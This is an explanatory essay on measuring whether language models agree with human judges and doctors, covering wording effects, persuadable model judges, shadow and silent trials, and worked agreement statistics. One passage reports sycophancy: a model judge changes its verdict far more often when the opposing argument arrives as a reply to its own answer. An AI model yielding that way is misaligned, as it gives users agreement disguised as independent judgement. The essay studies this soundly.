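In *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, Kieffaber et al. (2025) say that Choi's article has become the standard reply to predictions that AI will replace judges. They built a rival system, Arbitrus, which is a classifier rather than a language model, and report that it gave the same answer to every paraphrase in a smaller version of Choi's test. But a program that ruled the same way in every case would also pass, so the result doesn't show that Arbitrus's answers are correct.

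Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the prompt and to counterarguments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently to moral dilemmas when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements were untenable because the studies behind them had not allowed for such effects.

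Some of the apparent instability may come from the scoring. A program that looks for the letter "A" will miscount the answer "the first option", and rewording the instructions can make such answers more common. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines this by rewording each test's instructions in 12 ways and having another model assess the answers. But a later experiment with competing advocates shows that careful scoring wouldn't remove the problem in law.

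### Yes, no and doing nothing

Some changes of wording push a model's answers in a predictable direction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People often prefer inaction too, which psychologists call omission bias, but the models' preference was stronger.

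In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues also varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. In an imagined case with invented figures, a woman knows that her brother is evading tax. A model answers yes to "Should she report him?" in 20% of runs and no to "Should she keep quiet?" in 60%. Her choice is the same in both versions, but the second wording triples the share of runs that favour reporting him.

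Averaging the two versions gives 40% and cancels the model's bias towards answering "no", which favours silence in one version and reporting in the other. If 55% of people would report the brother, the remaining 15-point gap reflects the model's stronger preference for inaction. A researcher who used only one version couldn't separate this preference from the bias towards "no".

Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". PsyPost reports that the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. These models and GPT-4o all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

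In the closest newer test, *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models positively and negatively phrased versions of the same question in four evaluation tasks. They describe a framing bias, in which the phrasing skews the model's judgement. They didn't use Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, so their results can't show whether newer models still favour inaction.

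### A better advocate

A good judge is open to arguments from both sides, but one who always sides with the more skilful lawyer isn't really deciding the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how models handle this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which appeared first as a short paper in April 2026 and then in a longer version.

They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, with some models run at both higher and lower reasoning levels. Each judge received the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates and presented in random order, and named the winner.

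Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, it should have won half the time if only the merits mattered. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials and B wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins.

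All 20 set-ups were persuadable. Averaged over the pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows results for six judges, including the win rate in the most one-sided pairing, which was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between those two advocates with the arguments in reverse order.

| Model as judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most one-sided pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Changes expected between identical runs |
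|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 7–13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the order test) | 67% | 11% | 8–15% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 8–15% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 28–40% |

The last column roughly estimates how often two runs would give different verdicts, based on how often each model gave its most common verdict when it saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time, so two runs would differ in 3–6% of trials, depending on how the variation is spread across cases. Suttle and Lillis conclude that, in almost all the models, the order of the arguments changes verdicts more often than ordinary instability would. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, but chance alone could explain the changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Magistral's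 verdicts.

Suttle and Lillis checked unclear answers by hand and discarded only 0.15% of trials, so bad scoring can't explain these results. But the cases were hard, and a model's verdicts would presumably change less often on easy ones.

GPT-5 nano's verdicts were unstable, even though it seems the least open to persuasion in the table. It changed its verdict on reversal more than half the time, which limits its agreement with any fixed set of verdicts to 71%. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its original verdict, it switched 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 7% of such trials, which suggests that its original verdicts reflected a stable judgement of the case.

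The Claude models were easier to persuade in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when the opposing argument appeared in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from tuning a model to be helpful. A judge who argued with the model in a chat might therefore persuade it to agree and mistake that agreement for a second opinion.

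Legal content had some effect on who won. In each of eight contests, an advocate that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often than the same model without the summary, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Among the judges, Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the advocate who made fewer points, while the Qwen models tended to side with the one who made more. Arguments that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, though this may be because advocates turn to purpose when the wording is against them.

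Models with more reasoning were sometimes less persuadable, but the differences were small and inconsistent. Larger models were much less persuadable than smaller ones when given only one side. With two competing arguments, the pattern was less clear, probably because some small models couldn't identify the stronger argument.

No human judges took part, so it is unknown whether they are easier or harder to persuade than the models. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of only 0.12. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did. The models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last.

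### Which model gives the advice

The choice of model can matter even more than the choice of advocate. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five systems on whether to break a contract. The question comes from the theory of efficient breach. A seller has promised goods to one buyer, and another buyer offers more. The seller could break the promise, compensate the first buyer for the loss, and still make more money than by keeping it. Some legal theorists see nothing wrong with this, while others think money doesn't fully make up for a broken promise.

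In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 advised breach every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time, so GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same advice in only 3.9% of cases. According to Rizner, all of the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. Their advice may have differed because they gave different weight to keeping a promise.

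Models advised breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, when the contract specified the damages payable for breaking it. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect in people, who seem to treat such a clause as permission to breach. Telling a model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect. Claude Opus 4.1 became 24.4 points more likely to advise breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 21.0 points less likely, and GPT-5 advised it 100% of the time with or without the instruction.

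Rizner works for Filevine, the legal software company that issued the study as a working paper. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The study compares the models with one another, so it can't show which one advises as a practising lawyer would. Previous research suggests that businesses tend to see a contract as an option with a price, while ordinary people tend to see it as a moral commitment. A lawyer's advice might therefore depend on the client, and a model that always gave the same advice would suit only some clients.

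### What averaging can repair

Human experts' verdicts vary too, as the American sentencing and asylum decisions show. It would be unfair to reject a model for a level of disagreement that courts accept among judges.

But the fair comparison for a model that changes its answer with the wording is one judge who decides the same case twice, worded differently each time, rather than two judges who disagree. Cheung and colleagues come closest to making this comparison, and the people in their study didn't share the models' leaning towards "no". Litigants also usually can't choose their judge, whereas someone who consults a model can try several wordings and models until one gives the desired answer. Rizner suggests that parties to a contract agree on a "model of record" in advance. That would stop them shopping for a model, but they could still try different wordings unless they also agreed on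 the prompt.

Averaging over runs and wordings removes some of the variation. If the wordings are independent, the typical distance between the model's average answer and the experts' is

typical error = √(bias² + spread² / number of wordings)

Here the bias is the gap that would remain after averaging over infinitely many wordings, and the spread is the standard deviation between wordings. In the example of the brother's taxes, which uses people's answers instead of experts', the bias is 15 points and the spread is 20. The typical error is 25 points with one wording, 15.5 when averaging over 25 wordings and 15.0 when averaging over 2,000.

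The wordings also have to be balanced. If three quarters of them asked "Should she report him?" and the rest asked "Should she keep quiet?", the leaning towards "no" would no longer cancel out, and the average would be 30% instead of 40%.

Taking a majority vote across wordings can make a model's verdicts less accurate. If a model gives the wrong verdict in 60% of wordings, a vote over 101 independent wordings will be wrong about 98% of the time. A vote among several models has the same weakness when they share a bias, as most of the models that judged the Reddit quarrels did. Averaging GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 on breach of contract would give a figure near 50%, which describes neither model and would change if another model were added.

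A model can give a stable verdict even when the case is unclear. When it saw no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict in 97% of trials, although the judges who heard each appeal had disagreed.

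## How can shadowing a human decision-maker test the match?

A shadow trial tests a model on real decisions. A judge, doctor or official decides each case as usual, while a model receives the same file and records what it would have decided. The human never sees the model's decision, and it has no effect on the case. Researchers then compare the two sets of decisions. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) treat the two terms as synonyms in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

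### Benchmarks, replays and live trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers researchers settle in advance. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers put 150 questions about respiratory problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They finished the reference answers, scoring rules and analysis plan before any model answered, so they couldn't adjust the standard to suit the results. But the person who writes a benchmark question has already decided which facts matter, whereas a judge or doctor has to find them in the file.

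A replay runs the model on past cases and compares its answers with the recorded decisions, which makes very large tests practical. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven language models sorted 39,375 past patients of a Greek emergency department by urgency. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the physicians, with 61.7% agreement.

The record used in a replay may contain traces of the decision, as the European Court of Human Rights' statements of facts do. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 did so. The models in those 12 papers were much less accurate than the rest. A current model's training data may also include accounts of an old case. A shadow trial avoids both problems because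 the model answers before anyone has decided the case.

In a live trial, the people making the decisions see the model's output. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where about half of 103 clinical officers had a language model's help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, a difference that was not significant. A live trial can show whether a model helps, but it can't show how often the officers would have agreed with the model on their own, because they had already seen its advice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews AI in the courts and makes the same distinction between studies that compare AI with humans and studies of how its advice changes judges' decisions.

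Researchers don't always use these terms the same way. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* calls its test "shadow-mode", although it used records of 493 past hospital admissions. It recommends a shadow trial on new patients as the next step.

### A silent trial that caught a failure

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model predicted from an ultrasound whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. It reads images, not text, but the trial shows what a shadow phase can reveal. The kidney swells because urine doesn't drain properly. The condition often clears up without treatment, but some children need surgery, and finding out which can take years of scans and sometimes painful tests.

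The researchers first tested the model on a random fifth of their original collection of images. Given one kidney that had needed surgery and one that had not, the model assigned the higher risk to the one that had needed it 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, they ran the model silently on new patients. Clinicians treated the children as usual, while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. Its accuracy on such pairs fell to 50%, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

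The new patients were younger, and more of the kidneys that needed surgery were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 85%. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, in which it scored 91% or 92%, depending on the version.

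The first test could not have revealed the problem, because all its images came from the same collection. A language model could fail in a similar way if researchers tested it on clean text and a tribunal then gave it scanned files with the pages out of order.

Kwong and colleagues set the model's cut-off in advance, aiming to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, because missing one would be particularly harmful. In the second silent trial, the model caught at least 97% but also flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. They checked the results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught more than 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery in every group that had any, but some groups were tiny. Only six of the 75 scans of kidneys that needed surgery came from girls, and a model that missed 30% of such kidneys would still have a 12% chance of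 catching all six.

This also tested agreement with experts, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

### No common standard

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, looked for silent trials from 2015 to 2025. The researchers found 891 records, of which 75 met their criteria. The trials differed widely in terminology, purpose and reporting. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Relatively few reports covered how staff would use the system or what patients thought of it.

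No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value. Her co-author Melissa McCradden leads a project to write guidelines and wants silent trials to be compulsory before a hospital adopts an AI tool. She also warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. This is an even greater concern when the hospitals, or the courts, are in different countries.

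Even the purpose of shadowing varies. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) describes "shadow inference" mainly as a way to check that a model works with a hospital's computer systems and to get feedback. A model could pass that check even if it disagreed with the doctors about every patient.

### How to run one

Suppose an asylum tribunal works in English and Swahili and wants to know whether a model would decide as its judges do. The researchers should include every new case over a fixed period, because otherwise they might pick cases that suit the model. Several judges should take part, because a trial with one judge would measure only how well the model matches that person.

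The model must receive the same documents as the judge, at the same moment, and the court's computer system should send them automatically. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project* (2026) summarises a pilot in which judges themselves gave the AI tools excerpts or questions. That suits a research assistant but would spoil a shadow trial, because the judge's choice of excerpts would reveal what the judge considered important. If the judge questions the applicant in person, the model needs at least a transcript, which would still omit the applicant's tone and manner. A trial limited to cases that judges decide on paper would avoid this problem.

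The judge and the model must also decide without seeing each other's work. The system should time-stamp the model's decision and store it where no judge can open it, and nobody should give the model a judge's notes or draft.

The researchers record the model's version, prompt and settings and keep them the same throughout. Many studies omit these details. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of AI systems for eye images reported the model's version.

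Even with a fixed version and prompt, a model can give different answers to the same case. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, Wang (2026) re-ran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 decisions it had already made for home-care agencies, and it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. The researchers should therefore run each case more than once and decide beforehand which answer counts. The study of respiratory questions did this by using each model's first answer for the main comparison and a second only to measure consistency.

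For each case, the judge and the model both record a decision, their reasons and how confident they are. The reasons may show that they reached the same decision on different grounds. If the model is less confident when it disagrees with the judge, the tribunal could use low confidence to identify cases that need a judge's attention.

A second judge independently decides a random sample of the same files. This measures expert-to-expert agreement, without which the model's agreement rate means little.

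Other experts then review every disagreement and some of the agreements, without knowing which decision came from the model. The model's style may reveal which decision is its own, as GPT-4's did to most of the people in Aharoni and colleagues' study, so someone should put both sets of reasons into the same format. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the real clinician, without knowing the source, and marked what they disagreed with or found missing.

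Researchers have to set the pass mark before they see any results. In the study of older adults, the researchers planned to treat the models and the clinicians as equivalent if the number of reviewers' objections to each differed by no more than one per visit. Researchers also need to plan the sample size, which only 22% of the studies of eye-imaging systems reported doing.

If the developer updates the model or someone changes the prompt, the tribunal needs a new trial. Kwong and colleagues ran their second silent trial for this reason. A new version of a language model may appear before the first trial ends. The researchers could then test it on the stored files to catch obvious failures quickly, and then run a shorter shadow trial on new cases.

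### Four hundred invented cases

Suppose the tribunal's trial covers 400 cases, with these invented results:

| | Judge grants | Judge refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grants | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Model refuses | 40 | 220 | 260 |
| Total | 160 | 240 | 400 |

The judge and the model agree in 120 + 220 = 340 cases, or 85%. The judge grants 40% of applications and the model 35%, so chance alone would produce agreement in

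0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.53

or 53% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68.

The model refuses 40 of the 160 people whom the judge accepts (25%) but accepts only 20 of the 240 whom the judge refuses (8%). A tribunal that worried most about sending people back to danger would care much more about those 40 cases than about the total of 60 disagreements.

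The agreement rate also hides a difference between the languages. Suppose 300 of the files were in English and 100 in Swahili. For a share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Language of the file | Cases | Agreements | Agreement rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | 270 | 90% | ±3 points |
| Swahili | 100 | 70 | 70% | ±9 points |
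| Both | 400 | 340 | 85% | ±3 points |

If the tribunal had required at least 80% agreement after subtracting the margin of error, the model would have passed overall but failed in Swahili. The overall rate is high mostly because three quarters of the files are in English. With equal numbers of files in each language, the overall rate would be 80%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the model may not be the cause. If a second judge also agreed with the first on only 70% of the Swahili files, those cases would probably be harder, and the model would match the judges about as well as they match one another. If the second judge agreed with the first on 90% of the files in both languages, the model would be the likely cause. The researchers would need about 900 Swahili files to reduce that margin to 3 points for Swahili, so they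 may have to run that part of the trial for much longer.

Rare errors need large samples too. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the model's decisions and find no serious error, such as refusing someone whose file clearly shows a risk of torture. If the model made such errors in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A true error rate of about 1% is therefore still plausible. As a rule of thumb, when reviewers find no errors,

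highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases checked

In a tribunal that decided 10,000 cases a year, a rate of 1% would mean 100 serious errors a year. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cases without finding a serious error. If they found none in the 100 Swahili files, the rate for Swahili cases could still be as high as about 3%.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

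When the model and the human disagree, either or both could be wrong, or experts might accept both decisions. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 754 visits to two emergency departments in 2024. When the alarm was uncertain, the language model Mixtral 8x7B searched the patient's notes for more evidence. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 cases there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alarm went off. The patients did not meet the definition of sepsis, but most of the 50 alarms would still have been useful. The reviewers did not look at patients who had not set off the alarm, so it is unclear how common such grounds for suspicion were among them.

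Agreement can hide mistakes as well. Wang trained a small model on GPT-5.4-nano's past decisions about which care workers to contact when a shift needed filling. The two models disagreed in 77 of 880 test cases. A professional scheduler, who didn't know which model had made which decision, reviewed all 77 and a sample of 115 cases in which the models agreed. The scheduler sided with the small model in 48 of the disagreements and with GPT-5.4-nano in the other 29.

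Because the scheduler reviewed every disagreement but only some of the agreements, Wang weighted the results to represent all 880 cases. The small model was right in 88.8% of them and GPT-5.4-nano in 86.6%. These figures imply that both models were wrong in about 70 cases, nearly as many as the 77 in which they disagreed. A review of the disagreements alone would have missed all 70. (Wang's test was a replay that compared two models, with a single reviewer, so it supports the method of review rather than any conclusion about shadowing humans.)

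The same method would work for the tribunal. Suppose the reviewers of its 60 disagreements side with the judge in 27 and with the model in 18, and find both decisions defensible in 15. They also check 30 of the 120 cases in which both granted asylum and find no mistakes, and 30 of the 220 in which both refused and find three. Three mistakes in 60 might suggest an error rate of 5%, or 17 of the 340 agreements. But all three were refusals, so the right estimate is

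(0 / 30) × 120 + (3 / 30) × 220 = 22

shared mistakes. This is only a rough figure, since three mistakes in 30 are compatible with anything from about 5 to 58 in 220. It brings the model's estimated total to 27 + 22 = 49 mistakes and the judge's to 18 + 22 = 40.

### Does every disagreement need a human?

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, use a shadow phase as a pass-or-fail test for AI products. They are concerned that some companies sell a service as automated when hidden workers do most of the work. They define α as the share of decisions that the AI makes alone, and say a product with an α below 0.5 depends too much on human labour to count as an AI product.

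Before release, a system has to reach a target, which they set at 0.8, in two phases. In the first, it works on test data, and α is the share of its decisions in which its confidence is above a chosen level. In the second, it shadows a human who can't see its decisions. Each time the two disagree, the researchers label the task "Human-Required", and

α in the shadow phase = (all tasks − tasks with a disagreement) / all tasks

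The score α is simply the agreement rate. In the study's one case, an existing product had an α of 0.38. Its successor initially failed with 0.45, then passed with 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. Mairittha and colleagues don't say what the product did or how many tasks they tested, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.85 was chance agreement.

Counting every disagreement against the AI has some merit. It is cautious, requires no panel of reviewers, and prevents a company from explaining away awkward cases later. The shadow phase is also well designed, because the human decides without seeing the AI's answer.

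But the rule gives odd results. The model that refuses every asylum application would have passed in August 2025 by agreeing with US immigration judges about 81% of the time. A real judge might fail, since two randomly chosen judges in the 1974 barbiturates case would have agreed only about 72% of the time. The invented tribunal's model would pass with 0.85, despite scoring 0.70 on the Swahili files.

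The rule is also a poor guide to which cases need a human. It would label all 60 tribunal cases in which the judge and the model disagreed, although the reviewers thought the model was wrong in only 27 of them. It would label none of the 22 cases in which the judge and the model made the same mistake, so it would catch only 27 of the model's 49 mistakes.

It also has a practical problem, because a disagreement appears only after a human has decided the case. Once the trial ends and the model works alone, the tribunal can't know which of the model's decisions a judge would have disputed. The tribunal needs a warning sign it can see beforehand, such as low confidence, a missing document or the language of the file, and the trial's data can show which signs come before disagreements. The disagreements themselves are best treated as a list of cases to review first.

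### Trials in several countries

A trial in one country tests a model against that country's experts, under its laws. To test the match across cultures, researchers would need to run the same kind of trial in several countries, with local experts deciding local cases. For example, family courts in Cairo and Lyon would each supply files in their own language, containing the documents, family arrangements and arguments their judges normally see. Translated American cases would leave these out.

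Researchers should compare the model with the experts in each country and not with a pooled panel, and a second expert should decide some of the files in each place. These invented results for three countries show why:

| Country | Model and expert agree | Two experts agree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 84% | 2 points |
| B | 74% | 90% | 16 points |
| C | 68% | 67% | −1 point |

The model falls short in country B, where it often disagrees with experts who largely agree with one another. Its agreement rate is lowest in country C, but the experts there disagree with one another as often as the model disagrees with them. Developers who ranked the countries by agreement rate alone would wrongly focus on country C.

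The reviewers must also come from each culture and, for religious law, from the tradition that applies to the case. Otherwise, an English lawyer might mark a correct division of an Egyptian estate as wrong, or miss a mistake that any local judge would reject.

Where countries share a rule, researchers could also have their experts review some of each other's files. Many countries' asylum authorities, for example, apply the 1951 Refugee Convention's definition of a refugee, so Kenyan and German experts could exchange a sample of cases. If they disagreed about the same file, the difference would come from how experts apply the definition, and researchers shouldn't count it as the model's mistake.

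Shadow trials work well for studying the effect of language because the model's output has no consequences. The judge in Cairo decides a case once, but researchers can run the model on it several times, using the Arabic file or an English translation, with instructions in either language.

The sample has to be large enough in each country. If reviewers found no serious errors in 900 cases split equally among three countries, the rule of thumb would put the overall rate of serious errors at no more than about 0.3%. But each country would have only 300 cases, so a serious error rate of 1% in one of them would still be plausible.

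### Courts have not published one

As of October 2026, no court or tribunal appears to have published the results of a shadow trial of a language model. No government agency is known to have done so either, although some may have run trials and kept the results internal. In the pilots that courts have announced, such as the one described in the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), judges see the model's drafts, so the pilots can't measure how often judges and the model independently agree.

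A court that ran a shadow trial would have to decide who could read the model's decisions. An applicant whom the judge refused might want to show an appeal court that the model would have granted asylum. If the appeal court took this into account, the trial would affect the outcome of the case. But if the model's decisions stayed secret, reviewers might discover that a judge had made a clear legal mistake and say nothing while the government deported the applicant. One solution would be for reviewers to examine the disagreements before the appeal deadline and tell the applicant's lawyer about any clear mistake by the judge, without revealing the model's decision.

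## What does agreement in a shadow trial leave untested?

Suppose the invented asylum tribunal runs its trial well, and the model agrees with the judges as often as they agree with one another, in both English and Swahili. The tribunal still wouldn't know whether its judges are right, or how they would decide after seeing the model's answer. It would also be assuming that the model will behave the same way after the trial, and that a model that can predict good decisions will act on them when doing real work.

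### When the human is wrong

A judge and a model can agree and both be wrong, which is most likely when they have learned from the same decisions. Suppose the tribunal's judges have long disbelieved applicants who can't give exact dates, and the model learned the same pattern from their published decisions. When both wrongly refuse an applicant on this ground, the result counts as agreement.

The human's mistakes can also count against the model. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a test of STARA, a legal research system that Ho's laboratory at Stanford built around a language model. In 2010, US Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page survey to an opinion, listing federal officials whom the president could dismiss only for good cause. STARA found 93% of them in under an hour, plus at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. One was the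 director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from dismissal the court struck down about a decade later. A researcher who used Breyer's list as an answer key would have marked these additions as errors.

Sometimes later events show who was right. A judge who decides on bail is partly predicting whether the defendant will offend before trial. If the judge releases him, the court can find out. If the judge jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the human's own decisions select which cases have a known outcome. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 defendants:

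| | People | Offended before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and model both release | 600 | 90 |
| Judge releases, model would jail | 100 | 50 |
| Judge jails, model would release | 100 | unknown |
| Judge and model both jail | 200 | unknown |

The judge released 700 people, of whom 140 offended. The model would also have released 700, of whom between 90 and 190 would have offended, depending on how many offenders were among the 100 people whom only the model would have released. The model does better than the judge only if that number is below 50. The known outcomes show that the model would have jailed 50 offenders whom the judge released, but that isn't enough to conclude that the model was the better judge.

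In a 2018 study of bail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a strict judge releases 60% of defendants while a lenient one releases 80%. The researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have the model pick which of them to jail until 60% of that judge's defendants remain free. If fewer of those still free offended than of the people the strict judge released, the model chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method can't test the model's decisions about the 20% whom even the lenient judge jailed.

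Many decisions can't be checked against an outcome. If a tribunal refuses asylum and the government deports the applicant, the judge rarely hears what happened to her, and if the tribunal grants asylum, nobody learns whether she would have been safe at home. In such cases, a panel of reviewers is the best check available, but reviewers from the same court may share its assumptions. A psychologist who studies memory would be more likely than another asylum judge to notice that the tribunal expects people to remember dates better than they can.

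### Once judges see the model's answer

A court that adopts the model as an assistant will show its answers to the judges. A judge who reads a draft refusal may notice a document she had missed, or she may accept a mistake she wouldn't have made alone.

A shadow trial with a good review panel can estimate how accurate the model and the unaided judges are, but it can't show how the judges' accuracy changes once they see the model's answers. Suppose judges working alone are right in 80% of the cases that the model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong, and that seeing its answers changes these rates to 95% and 50%. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judges' overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90.5%, although their error rate in the cases the model gets wrong rises from 30% to 50%. If the judges' rates stay the same, seeing the model's answers improves their overall accuracy only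 when the model is right in more than about 57% of cases.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on judges who use a language model. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, roughly half of all those in Pakistan, to three groups. Two groups had access to JudgeGPT, and the control group did not. The researchers then compared how much the groups used it.

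| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only (control group) | 182 | – | – |

Court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where different shares of judges were in the first group to be trained. In the median district, where this share was about 20%, they estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no trained judges, or 6.3% of an average district's total. If only the trained judges became faster, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases, which seems a lot for a tool they opened once or twice a week. The estimate also uses only one year of records after the training.

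The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and the drop is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. This result is mildly reassuring, since a large number of bad decisions would probably have led to more appeals. But losing parties don't always appeal wrong decisions, and it will take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse.

The trial did not measure whether JudgeGPT changed judges' verdicts, but the chat records suggest that it may have changed some. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. But in about a fifth, they asked the model to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an opinion without much input from them.

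Researchers running a shadow trial would have to ask judges not to consult any language model about the cases. Otherwise, the supposedly independent human decision might come partly from the model under test. Judges may use these tools even when a study doesn't provide them. Before the JudgeGPT experiment, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with language models. At the follow-up, 55% of the control group called themselves frequent users of generative AI, though none of them had access to JudgeGPT. Ho and Martin also cite a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60% of whom had used at least one AI tool in their work.

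The Los Angeles County Superior Court's pilot is much smaller. It began in February 2026 with a tool from Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings in civil cases. One judge worried that courts might get stuck on the tool's initial analysis if it were later used to draft tentative decisions on prisoners' claims of racial bias.

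Learned Hand says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026, and none appear to have come out since. A court spokesperson said testing used motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also allows tests on live cases. If the spokesperson is right, the court could rerun the tool on those motions and publish how often the tool's draft reached the same result as the judge.

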